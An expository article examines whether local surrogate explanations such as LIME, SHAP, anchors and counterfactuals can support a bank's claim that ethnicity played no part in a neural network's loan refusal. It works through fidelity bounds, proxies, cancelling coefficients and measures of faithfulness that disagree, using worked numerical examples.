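# Can a local explanation rule out hidden criteria in a neural network's decision?

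## Local surrogate explanations and the claim they are asked to support

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular output, such as rating a loan application too risky. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. People ask for both because many accurate models, especially deep neural networks, are black boxes, meaning that outsiders can observe the outputs but the internal workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add two further distinctions. Post-hoc methods, which include most explanation methods, are applied to a model after training. Model-agnostic methods do not depend on how the model is built, so they can be used on any black box.

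Some of the best-known methods of this kind build a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case and serves as the explanation of that case. The person concerned usually receives a short list of reasons, and it is natural to take the list as complete and conclude, for example, that ethnicity did not influence the decision because it is not listed. This conclusion is an exclusion claim, a statement that a named criterion did not influence a decision. Whether the explanation supports such a claim depends on how the list is produced and on which exclusion claim is being made, since there are several.

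### A refused applicant

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network that takes about twenty inputs, including income, existing debts, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), length of credit history and postcode. The network estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the bank refuses everyone above a cut-off. One applicant receives a refusal letter with an explanation that names two factors, high credit utilisation and short credit history. The letter doesn't list the network's inputs, so the applicant cannot tell whether ethnicity is among them and asks whether it mattered. The bank, which in many places has a legal duty to give reasons, points to the explanation and answers that ethnicity played no part.

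### How LIME produces the two reasons

The letter could well have been produced with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME first generates many altered copies of the applicant's file, called neighbours, each with some of the entries changed. One of the paper's reported timings uses 5,000 copies. As the paper describes it, a copy either keeps or loses each component of the case, such as a word of a text or a patch of an image, so a string of ones and zeros can represent it. For tables of figures, such as a loan file, the software uses the training data to find replacement values.

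LIME then submits every copy to the network and records the output. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real file, and finally it fits a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted outputs. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions, the numbers that the explanation assigns to the inputs as their contributions to the output. In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

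$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the network, $G$ is the class of simple models on offer and $g$ is a candidate from it. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of the imitation,

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ its string of ones and zeros, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ a width that somebody has to choose. $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. For linear explanations it is zero as long as $g$ has at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite beyond that, so an explanation can never list more than $K$ factors. Finding the exact minimum is intractable. LIME therefore selects $K$ features with the Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then computes their weights by least squares.

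If the bank set $K=2$, the surrogate behind the letter might start with a risk of 0.10, add 0.35 if utilisation is as high as the applicant's, and add 0.20 if the history is as short as the applicant's (these figures are invented). The other eighteen inputs would have coefficients of zero however the network used them, because $K=2$ allows only two inputs to have nonzero coefficients.

The width $\sigma$ fixes the neighbourhood, the set of inputs around the explained case on which the surrogate is fitted and meant to hold. It has no natural value. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, note that the tabular version of LIME sets $\sigma=0.75$ without a stated reason, and that $K$ is 6 by default. They explained the predictions of a random forest on a standard dataset of wines and varied the width. Increasing it from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features for the same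 wine. At 0.1 every attribution was zero, because nearly all the weight was on the case itself, which left the regression nothing else to fit. The problem can arise even with a single input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, plotted a score that depends on one variable and fitted straight lines around the same point over different ranges. The line rose or fell depending on the range.

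Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on the case, and it has several measures that can disagree. The researchers suggested estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing the user that estimate, which the applicant's letter does not include.

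### SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations

A bank could equally have used SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among the members of a team. The inputs are the team and the network's output is the payout. Let the inputs join one at a time, in every possible order, and record how far the expected output moves when a given input joins. The average of those movements is its attribution. For input $j$ out of $d$ inputs,

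$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq[d]\setminus j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup j,x)-v(J,x)\bigr).$$

Here $J$ is a set of inputs that have already joined, and $v(J,x)$ is the average output when those inputs are fixed at the applicant's values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $J$ come before $j$.

With two inputs the sum can be done by hand. Suppose the average risk is 20% when nothing about the applicant is known, 45% once utilisation is fixed at the applicant's value, 30% once history alone is fixed, and 65% with both. Utilisation adds 25 points if it is fixed first and 35 if it is fixed second, so its attribution is the average, 30. History adds 10 or 20, which averages to 15. The two attributions must add up to the difference between the average and the applicant's score, here 45 points. Lundberg and Lee call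 this property local accuracy. They prove that only one additive attribution combines it with missingness (an absent input gets zero) and consistency (if an input's contribution grows, its attribution does not fall). With twenty inputs there are 1,048,576 sets to average over, so in practice software estimates the values.

The definition leaves open how the remaining inputs vary. Lundberg and Lee start from a conditional expectation, which lets the remaining inputs vary as they would among people who share the fixed values, and then simplify by treating the inputs as independent. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works with the widely used "interventional" version, which combines the applicant's fixed entries with the remaining entries of people drawn from the whole population. This can pair a 22-year-old's age with a thirty-year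 credit history. Such a combination is an off-support input, meaning one that does not occur in real data. The method still feeds it to the network and uses the network's response to compute the attribution.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the same three researchers who devised LIME, replaces the weighted list with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case satisfies and under which the model almost always gives the same output. For the applicant, the rule might be to refuse if utilisation is above 80% and the history is shorter than two years. The rule's precision is the share of cases meeting the conditions that get the same output as the applicant, and the paper requires at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. One of the paper's examples, from data of the lending website Lending Club, predicts a bad loan whenever the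 FICO credit score is 649 or less. Anchors come closer than the other methods to containing an exclusion claim, since by definition changes to the remaining features "do not matter" while the rule holds. However, the precision threshold still allows up to one in twenty of the cases that meet the conditions to get a different output.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a change, a program looks for an input $x'$ close to the original $x$ to which the model gives the desired output $y'$:

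$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The distance $d$ they recommend adds up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies in the data. It favours counterfactuals that change few inputs. They also advise giving a person more than one counterfactual, since there are usually several. Günther and colleagues distinguish a strong counterfactual, which is the nearest input with a different output, from a weak one, which is any input with a different output. Practical search programs guarantee only the weak kind.

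The word "surrogate" is used loosely. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that it often means a helper model that fully mimics the original, rather than one that approximates only an aspect such as the attributions, but applies the word to both because the two are hard to tell apart. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP (the regression form of SHAP), all fit a linear model to the black box near a case and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They are stricter about what counts as an approximation, requiring it to take the same inputs as the model it approximates. A surrogate whose inputs are on/off switches fails this requirement when the network takes continuous inputs, because it can switch the applicant's utilisation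 on or off but cannot take a value such as 60%.

LIME is a local surrogate in the plain sense, and also in the strict sense when it runs on the original inputs, as it did in the wine experiment. The simple model need not be linear. *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019), a software toolbox, breaks surrogate methods into interchangeable steps, and one of its examples fits a small decision tree. SHAP attributions are the coefficients of a surrogate whose inputs are on/off switches. An anchor is at most a partial surrogate, because it predicts the output only inside its own region. A counterfactual is a single point on the far side of the decision boundary, so it is not a surrogate.

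### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, that the law forbids as a basis for a decision. A proxy is a permitted feature, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected attribute. The usual example is postcode, which carries information about ethnicity where ethnic groups tend to live in different districts. Combinations are harder to spot. Type of employer, years at the current address and number of dependants may each carry little information about ethnicity but a good deal together, and a neural network is well suited to picking up such a combination without anyone intending it.

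Removing inputs that look suspicious does not reliably reduce bias. Wachter and colleagues cite work by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which a model became slightly more racially biased, and also less accurate, when it was built mainly on features that people judged to be fair.

Discrimination law makes a distinction similar to the one between an attribute and its proxies. The European Union's Race Equality Directive, for example, separates direct from indirect discrimination (EUR-Lex, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC of 29 June 2000*, 2000). Direct discrimination means treating a person worse, because of racial or ethnic origin, than someone else in a similar position is, has been or would be treated (Better Regulation, *Article 2 Concept of discrimination*, 2000). The word "would" matters for a case like the applicant's because it allows a comparison with a hypothetical version of the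 same person who has a different ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a particular origin at a disadvantage compared with others, unless it has an objective justification.

The resemblance is only partial. Indirect discrimination concerns the effect on a group, and a criterion can have that effect whether or not the network gains anything from the information about ethnicity that the criterion carries. Wachter and colleagues also point out that showing a protected variable influenced a decision does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, since there may be a justification. An exclusion claim is a factual statement about a model, and whether it is true is one part of the legal question.

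### What "ethnicity played no part" can mean

The bank's sentence has at least six meanings. It may apply to the applicant's case alone, to all the files in the neighbourhood of the applicant's, or to the network's behaviour on every applicant. At each scope, it may mean only that ethnicity did not act as an input in its own right, or also that it did not act through proxies. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that an explanation must rest on falsifiable propositions to be useful for contesting a decision. All six meanings are falsifiable, since each could be refuted by a single observation.

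| Scope of the claim | Refutes "not directly" | Refutes "not through a proxy" |
|---|---|---|
| This case | The applicant's file gets an approval when only the ethnicity entry changes | The applicant's file gets an approval when only a proxy changes, say from the applicant's postcode to one typical of another ethnic group |
| The neighbourhood | Two files in the neighbourhood differ only in ethnicity and get different decisions | Two files in the neighbourhood differ only in a proxy and get different decisions |
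| The whole model | Two such files exist anywhere among possible applicants | Two such files exist anywhere among possible applicants |

A flip test consists of changing one attribute of a case, holding the rest fixed and observing the output. Every cell of the table describes the result of one such test. A counterfactual search can look for such a result if it can change only the protected features, and Sokol and colleagues propose this restricted search as a check for disparate treatment.

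If ethnicity is not an input, every claim in the "not directly" column is true without further inquiry. This makes "we do not collect ethnicity" sound conclusive, but it does not settle the claims in the proxy column. When a change of postcode turns the refusal into an approval, postcode mattered, but it may have mattered because of local house prices. The change refutes the claim that no stand-in for ethnicity made a difference, but it does not establish that the network was picking up ethnicity. A bank that means to deny only the second should word its claim accordingly.

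A claim about the whole model entails the claim about the neighbourhood, which entails the claim about the case. If changing only the ethnicity on the applicant's own file turns the refusal into an approval, all three claims are refuted. The same result for a file at the other end of the income scale refutes only the claim about the whole model.

Establishing a version of the claim also takes far more work than refuting it. One query per alternative ethnicity is enough for the applicant's case, but for the neighbourhood every pair must be checked. If ethnicity is one of the twenty inputs and the other nineteen could take only two values each, there would already be 524,288 combinations to check. Whether a criterion puts a group at a disadvantage depends on rates, so no single pair of files can settle it. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analyses to be the best tools for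 finding systematic bias, and doubt that explanations of individual decisions help much.

Even the claim about the single case is ambiguous. Suppose the network refuses everybody whose utilisation exceeds 90% and also refuses everybody from one ethnic group, and the applicant falls under both rules. Changing only the ethnicity entry would not reverse the refusal, and neither would lowering only the utilisation. Ethnicity therefore made no difference to the decision, but most people would still deny that it played no part. That stronger claim can be refuted only by comparing two other files, both with the lower utilisation but with different ethnicities, one refused and one approved. Those files belong to the neighbourhood, so anyone who means "played no part" in the ordinary sense is making a claim about more than the single case.

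### Naming a criterion and leaving it out

If the applicant's letter had named ethnicity, it would have been evidence against the bank, because a surrogate normally attributes a decision to ethnicity when changing the ethnicity entry changed the network's output. The evidence would not be conclusive, since a surrogate can fit badly or credit one input with the effect of a correlated one. A letter that omits ethnicity is not equally strong evidence in the bank's favour. Two early papers warned against treating it that way, one more precisely than the other.

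Lipton warned more generally that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when somebody optimises them to satisfy the people who asked. The result may be a plausible account that is wrong, "deliberately or not". As an analogy, he cites journalists and social scientists to argue that admissions and hiring decisions attributed to virtues such as leadership or originality often disguise racial or gender discrimination. The stated reason may even be sincere. He reports no experiment on a model, and he does not spell out why a criterion missing from an explanation could still have affected the decision.

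Wachter and colleagues write that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, then the treatment of that person depends on race. This follows because the distance function penalizes every change, so the search should have dropped any change of race that was not needed. But they caution that a counterfactual leaving a protected attribute unchanged "cannot be used as evidence that the attribute was irrelevant to the decision", because counterfactuals describe only some of the things on which a decision depends.

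In one example, researchers trained a small neural network with 941 weights on a dataset of American law students. It predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score in the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Models trained on these data are known to pick up a bias against black students. For five students, the researchers then searched for the smallest change to the student's data that would give an average predicted grade. The two black students got explanations of the form "if your LSAT was 33.5, and you were white", while the three white students got explanations that mentioned only the LSAT. The same network produced all five predictions, so a white student who inferred from the explanation that the network ignored race would have been wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake from that explanation.

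Details of the search also affected which students' explanations mentioned race. In a first run, which treated race as a continuous number and used a cruder distance measure, the search changed race for all five students, to values such as 0.9 and −0.4 that no student could have. Once the program allowed only 0 or 1, the search no longer changed race for the white students.

The same pattern appears in the anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model, made of 400 decision trees, that predicts whether people released from prison will be re-arrested. One anchor for a predicted re-arrest has these conditions: male, black, one to five prior convictions, not married, and crime not against property. They conclude that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. An anchor they print for the opposite prediction, from the same model, does not include race; its conditions are no prior convictions,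 no prison violations and crime not against property.

A local explanation may therefore omit a factor for many reasons other than irrelevance. A counterfactual shows one way to change the decision when there are others, an anchor gives one sufficient condition, and LIME lists at most $K$ factors. The applicant could have received the same two reasons whether ethnicity was the network's third most important factor or the network ignored it.

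Suppose an explanation method names ethnicity in 40% of the cases where the network used it and in 2% of the cases where it did not. (Both figures are made up.) A reader who starts out thinking it 50% likely that the network used ethnicity should raise that to about 95% if the explanation names ethnicity, because naming is twenty times likelier when the network used it. If the explanation omits ethnicity, the reader should lower the estimate only to about 38%, because omission is common whether the network used ethnicity (60%) or not (98%). An omission is therefore some evidence that the network did not use a criterion, provided the method would often have named that criterion if the network had used it. The bank would have to show that the method meets this condition, and a letter listing two reasons does not show it. If the 40% is really zero, because of the cap on $K$ or because somebody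 chose the settings with the result in mind, the omission should leave the reader's estimate at about 50%.

An omission proves something definite in one case. If a counterfactual is strong, meaning that it is the nearest input with a different output, then every nearer input gets the same decision as the applicant. So if changing the ethnicity entry alone counts as a smaller step than the change in the explanation, it would not have reversed the refusal. This establishes the weaker reading of the direct claim about this case, but nothing about proxies or other applicants. It also requires a proof that the counterfactual is the nearest one. The search that Wachter and colleagues use can get stuck in local minima, so they run it repeatedly from random starting points and keep the best result.

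## How a close-fitting explanation can leave out a criterion

If omitting a criterion from the surrogate is not enough to support a bank's exclusion claim, the bank may also cite how closely the surrogate fits the network. Suppose it tests the two-factor surrogate behind the applicant's letter on 1,000 neighbours of the applicant's file, and the surrogate and the network reach the same decision on 970 of them. Local fidelity, the share of the neighbourhood on which the two agree, is then 97%, and the disagreement rate is 3%. Even with this close a fit, a criterion missing from the surrogate can matter a great deal for a small group.

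### What 97% fidelity allows

Suppose that ethnicity is one of the network's inputs and that 40 of the 1,000 neighbours belong to the applicant's minority group. The figure of 97% leaves open where the 30 disagreements lie, and all of them may lie in that group:

| | Minority neighbours (40) | Other neighbours (960) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the surrogate | 10 | 240 |
| Refused by the network | 40 | 240 |
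| Disagreements | 30 | 0 |

The surrogate refuses the quarter of each group with both high utilisation and a short history. The network does the same with the 960 others but refuses every member of the minority, so its decision differs from the surrogate's for 75% of the minority.

The general rule follows from splitting the disagreements by group. Let $e$ be the disagreement rate in the whole neighbourhood, $p$ the group's share of it, $d_G$ the disagreement rate inside the group and $d_R$ the rate among the rest. Then

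$$e=p\,d_G+(1-p)\,d_R\;\ge\;p\,d_G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_G\le\min\!\left(1,\frac{e}{p}\right).$$

Here $e/p$ is 0.03/0.04, or 75%. The table shows a case that reaches this bound, so no tighter one is possible without more information. If the neighbours carry weights, as in LIME, the same bound holds with weighted shares. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) decomposes overall squared error in the same way, as an average of the errors in each region, weighted by the region's share of the neighbourhood.

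Under this bound, overall fidelity must be very high to guarantee close agreement within a small group. To guarantee at most 5% disagreement within a group that makes up 4% of the neighbourhood, the overall disagreement rate must not exceed 0.2%, or two neighbours in 1,000. If the overall rate equals or exceeds the group's share, the explanation could disagree with the network on every member of the group. For a 4% group, 95% fidelity allows this because the overall disagreement rate is 5%.

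The worst case is close to what one should expect if the suspicion is true, because a surrogate does not err at random. It errs where the network departs from the listed factors, so if the network penalises an unlisted characteristic, the errors will gather among the people who have it. If the 30 errors did fall at random, only about one would land in the group.

A surrogate can also score highly without identifying any factor. If the network refused 970 of the 1,000 neighbours, a surrogate that always predicted refusal would score 97%. Burger therefore recommends comparing the surrogate with an explicit reference, such as a constant prediction. The score is then one minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the reference's error, so a perfect imitation scores 1 and a surrogate that does only as well as the reference scores 0.

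Many fidelity figures are $R^2$ values, which compare the surrogate with the network's scores instead of its decisions. Gaudel and colleagues found that the LIME surrogates they plotted for the wine data accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the model's output. A surrogate with a much higher $R^2$ can still miss a large effect on a few people. Suppose the scores have a variance of 0.1 and the network adds 50 percentage points to the risk of the minority, who are 4% of the neighbours and otherwise resemble the rest. Leaving out ethnicity adds $0.04\times0.96\times0.5^2=0.0096$ to the surrogate's mean squared error, so $R^2$ can still be 0.90.

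### Keeping only the top few factors

The cap on the number of factors, $K$, is the most direct way to leave out a criterion. Suppose the network follows the letter's surrogate (0.10, plus 0.35 for high utilisation and 0.20 for a short history) but also adds 0.15 for belonging to the minority. If the bank refuses anyone above 0.50, it refuses a minority applicant with high utilisation and a long history at 0.60, but accepts an otherwise identical applicant from the majority at 0.45. With $K=2$, the surrogate omits ethnicity. Its $R^2$ is still 0.98 if the two listed conditions each hold independently for half of the neighbours and 4% of the neighbours belong to the minority.

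Selecting inputs by fit also makes rare ones less likely to be chosen, because an input's contribution to the fit depends on how many neighbours have it as well as on the size of its effect. In this example, an input that half of the neighbours have and that changes the risk by only six points improves the fit more than ethnicity, which changes the risk by fifteen points but is rarer. Raising $K$ to 3 would therefore not necessarily add ethnicity to the list.

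### Widths and bins that cancel a coefficient

A criterion can receive a coefficient of zero even when the surrogate can include every input. By default, LIME divides the range of each numerical input into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data, and the surrogate uses only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the case. Each coefficient then reflects the difference between the average output inside that bin and the average outside it, and this difference can be zero.

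Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out when this happens for a linear model, in a slightly simplified version of LIME that weights copies by $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, with $\nu$ as the width. Consider an input scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, such as the proportion of a postcode's residents who belong to the applicant's ethnic group. If the applicant's value is $\xi$ and the middle of its bin is $m$, their condition for a zero coefficient becomes

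$$\nu^2=\frac{\xi-m}{m},$$

provided the right-hand side is positive. At that width the weighted copies centre exactly on the middle of the bin, so the higher and lower values outside it balance. An applicant at 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67, whose middle is 0.337, which gives a critical width of about 0.69. The surrogate then assigns the input zero however heavily the network weights it.

They also showed the effect in an experiment. The model was $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, with eight further inputs that had no effect on its output. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two active inputs coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both matter equally. At a width of 0.53, only the second coefficient vanished. Someone could choose such a width deliberately or by accident.

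Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) later analysed the default software in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and proved that with enough copies the coefficients settle near fixed values that can be calculated. When the width is very large and there are four bins, a coefficient is 4/3 times the average output in the applicant's bin minus the overall average, with the subtraction done first. Suppose the average risk is 20%, 50%, 80% and 50% in the four bins. An applicant in the second bin gets a coefficient of zero, although moving to either neighbouring bin would change the average risk by 30 points. Other results in the paper favour LIME. If no cap limits the number of factors, an input that the model ignores gets zero apart from sampling noise, and for a linear model LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones.

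### Effects of opposite sign

This kind of cancellation can also happen without bins. Suppose the network adds 20 points of risk for minority applicants who rent their homes and subtracts 20 for those who own them, and half of the neighbours used to fit the surrogate rent. A surrogate that adds up separate effects will give ethnicity an average effect of zero, even though ethnicity added 20 points to the risk score of this applicant, who rents.

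SHAP also averages, but over the orders in which inputs are added. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, point out that an input that influences the decision can get a zero or low attribution because its contributions cancel. Suppose a model has two inputs, ethnicity and housing status. Fixing the applicant's ethnicity first lowers the expected risk from 30% to 20%, while fixing it after housing status raises the risk from 30% to 40%. The attribution for ethnicity is the average of −10 and +10 percentage points, which is zero. Proofs about zero attributions go further than this example.

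An explanation can also include inputs that the model didn't use for a particular decision. Amoukou and Brunel consider a model that uses one pair of inputs when a sixth input is negative and another pair when it is positive. For a person whose sixth input is negative, SHAP can still attribute part of the score to the second pair, because it averages over cases in which the sixth input changes sign. This happens even when the inputs are independent and the SHAP values are computed exactly.

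### Correlated inputs

A surrogate can also fit well when it names the wrong one of two correlated criteria. Suppose 200 of 1,000 real neighbours belong to the minority and the network refuses exactly those 200. One postcode district also contains 200 of the neighbours, 180 of them from the minority. If the bank lets the surrogate use postcode but not ethnicity, the surrogate can fit the rule "refuse if the applicant lives in the district". The rule is wrong about the 20 majority neighbours inside the district and the 20 minority neighbours outside it, so its fidelity is 96%. The letter would then give postcode as the reason for the refusal, although the network used ethnicity.

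If the surrogate could use both inputs, ethnicity would fit perfectly in this example and the regression would identify it. But when the two inputs are almost perfectly correlated, many ways of dividing the weight between them fit almost equally well. Mumuni and Mumuni note that the coefficients then no longer give adequate information about what each input contributes.

Default tabular LIME draws each numerical input independently, as Garreau and von Luxburg stress, so the neighbours it generates don't preserve correlations between those inputs. This helps to separate the inputs' effects but produces combinations that fall outside the real data distribution. Burger measured how often such sampling produces impossible records, such as ones with negative capital gains, using five numerical columns of a census dataset. Independent Gaussian noise produced them 72.86% of the time, and noise that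 preserved the correlations did no better, at 73.20%. Capital gains and capital losses are mostly zero in these data, so symmetrical noise pushes each of them below zero about half the time, whether or not it preserves correlations.

Sampling whole records of real people avoids impossible combinations of features but restores the correlations between them. A provider therefore has to choose between neighbours that separate ethnicity from postcode and neighbours that could exist. Fidelity is not enough to decide which to use, because two surrogates can fit about equally well and yield different explanations. When Burger varied the sampling for 250 people from the census data, the coefficients changed without a comparable change in how well the surrogates predicted the model's outputs on fresh inputs.

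### Criteria without a name

The surrogate's explanation can only include factors that are among its inputs, so if ethnicity is not an input, it cannot appear, even if the network picks up a proxy for it. Suppose the network adds 30 points of risk for one combination of employer type, years at the current address and number of dependants that is common only in the minority group. If each condition holds independently for half of the artificial neighbours, an additive surrogate gives each a coefficient of 7.5 points, a quarter of the combination's effect. All three rank far below utilisation and history, and even if a letter listed them, the reader would see three innocuous reasons.

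The fidelity bound is also harder to apply here. An artificial copy of a file has no ethnicity unless the file has an entry for it, so nobody can count the minority neighbours. The bank would need real applicants who are near the case and whose ethnicity it knows or can estimate.

### How large the errors are in practice

Burger's first experiment shows how an average can hide errors close to the case. The model was a small neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. For each of 50 cases on its decision boundary, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 neighbours and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the case. The inner region contains about 4.4% of the neighbourhood, so its errors make up only about 9% of the total. Compared with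 a constant prediction, the surrogates scored 0.742 overall and 0.258 near the case. These cases were hard because they all lay on the boundary, but applicants who narrowly miss a loan are in the same position.

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, tested LIME on credit data. They trained a model made of explicit rules, turned LIME's explanations of its positive predictions (such as "loan denied") into rules with up to three conditions, and applied those rules to a test set. The false positive rate, which is the share of people without a positive prediction who still matched one of the rules, was 19.78% on the FICO credit-risk data, 15.71% on the German credit data and 3.33% on a set of loan applications. When a person meets every stated condition for refusal but is not refused, either the model uses a criterion the explanation leaves out or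 the explanation has a threshold in the wrong place.

These rates do not carry over directly to the applicant's letter, because the researchers adapted LIME to a task it was not designed for and the model was not a neural network. Even a false positive rate of zero would not show that an explanation gives every reason for a decision. Explanations taken from the model's own rules had that rate, but Zhong and colleagues allow such an explanation to give one reason when several apply. They suggest adding a notice that there may be others.

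For differences between groups, the most direct evidence comes from Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They fitted a surrogate to each person's case and checked whether it gave the same prediction as the model for that person. They then averaged the agreement by sex or race. This is fidelity on the explained cases themselves, not across a neighbourhood. With LIME and neural networks, they found:

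| Prediction | Groups | Worst-off group's fidelity below the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 points | 12.2 points |
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 points | 20.6 points |
| Re-offending | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |

Overall fidelity exceeded 85% for every model, yet in the bar exam data the surrogates gave the wrong prediction for more than a fifth of the group with the poorest explanations. Such a group can be the majority, since the two income figures together imply that the sex with the poorer explanations made up about two thirds of the people.

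SHAP showed no gaps when it used all the inputs, but its local accuracy property guarantees a match on the explained case, so this result isn't evidence of greater insight. Gaps appeared when its explanations used only a subset of the inputs. LIME's gaps also widened as its explanations used fewer inputs, which matters for a letter that gives only two reasons.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a result that links these gaps to discrimination. If disparity is the difference between two groups' rates of a given prediction, then the model's disparity and the surrogate's differ by exactly the difference between the surrogate's mean errors for the two groups. In the table of 1,000 neighbours, the network refuses 100% of one group and 25% of the other. The surrogate refuses 25% of both, so it shows no disparity, and its mean errors for the two groups differ by the full 75 points.

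### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

A provider could try to avoid these difficulties by using one of the many alternatives to fidelity. However, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three well-known alternatives can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In what follows, $s(x)$ is the model's score in favour of the decision, here the refusal.

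Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict what happens when the inputs change. For a random change $I$ and attributions $\phi$, it is the average squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to the set $R$ of factors the explanation names. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only those factors remain, $s(x)-s(x^{R})$, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those factors are removed, $s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$, so higher is better.

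Their example has four on/off inputs, all on, and a score of 20. Switching off one input alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Three explanations each name the two inputs to which they give the largest attributions (the letters are added here):

| Explanation | Attributions | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
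| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the most faithful on one measure. The ranking changes between measures because the inputs work in combination. Inputs 1 and 2 have the largest effects when switched off one at a time, but without the other inputs they produce a score of only 1, so explanation A does badly on sufficiency.

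Suppose input 1 is ethnicity. Removing it alone would take away 12 of the 20 points, more than removing any other single input would. Explanations B and C both leave it out, yet a bank could truthfully report that, of the three explanations it considered, B had the best sufficiency or C had the best comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model and that each measure tests a different claim, so they do not conclude that two of the measures are mistaken. The choice of measure has to depend on how people use the explanation. An exclusion claim concerns what the explanation leaves out, so good sufficiency supports it only weakly. The stated reasons may be enough for a refusal, but ethnicity may be enough too. Of the eight measures they analyse, the closest match is the prediction gap on unimportant features, which disturbs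 the inputs outside the top group and records how much the output changes. But this gap is also an average, so it can be small even when the output changes a lot for a few of the disturbed files.

### What better methods repair

Defenders of local surrogates can fairly reply that many of these failures come from particular settings of LIME, and that researchers have improved on them. Gaudel and colleagues' S-LIME generates copies at a distance that matches the chosen width, instead of weighting them afterwards. Narrow neighbourhoods therefore no longer force every coefficient to zero, and for a smooth model the coefficients approach the true local slopes. For a model whose output moves in steps, such as a random forest, those slopes are themselves zero. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that HF-LIME, which uses a more flexible surrogate, had significantly lower error than LIME on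 every dataset and classifier tested. *ABLE* (2025) lists several other variants that improve the sampling.

Repeating a LIME explanation can reveal omissions caused by chance, but not systematic ones. LIME draws its copies at random, so a factor can drop off the list in one run and return in the next. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, repeated each LIME explanation ten times and found the results for fault detection very consistent. But at Garreau and von Luxburg's critical width, the coefficient is close to zero in every run, and using more copies brings it closer. An uncertainty interval computed from those runs would be narrow and centred on zero, so a reader could mistake the omission for evidence that the factor has no effect.

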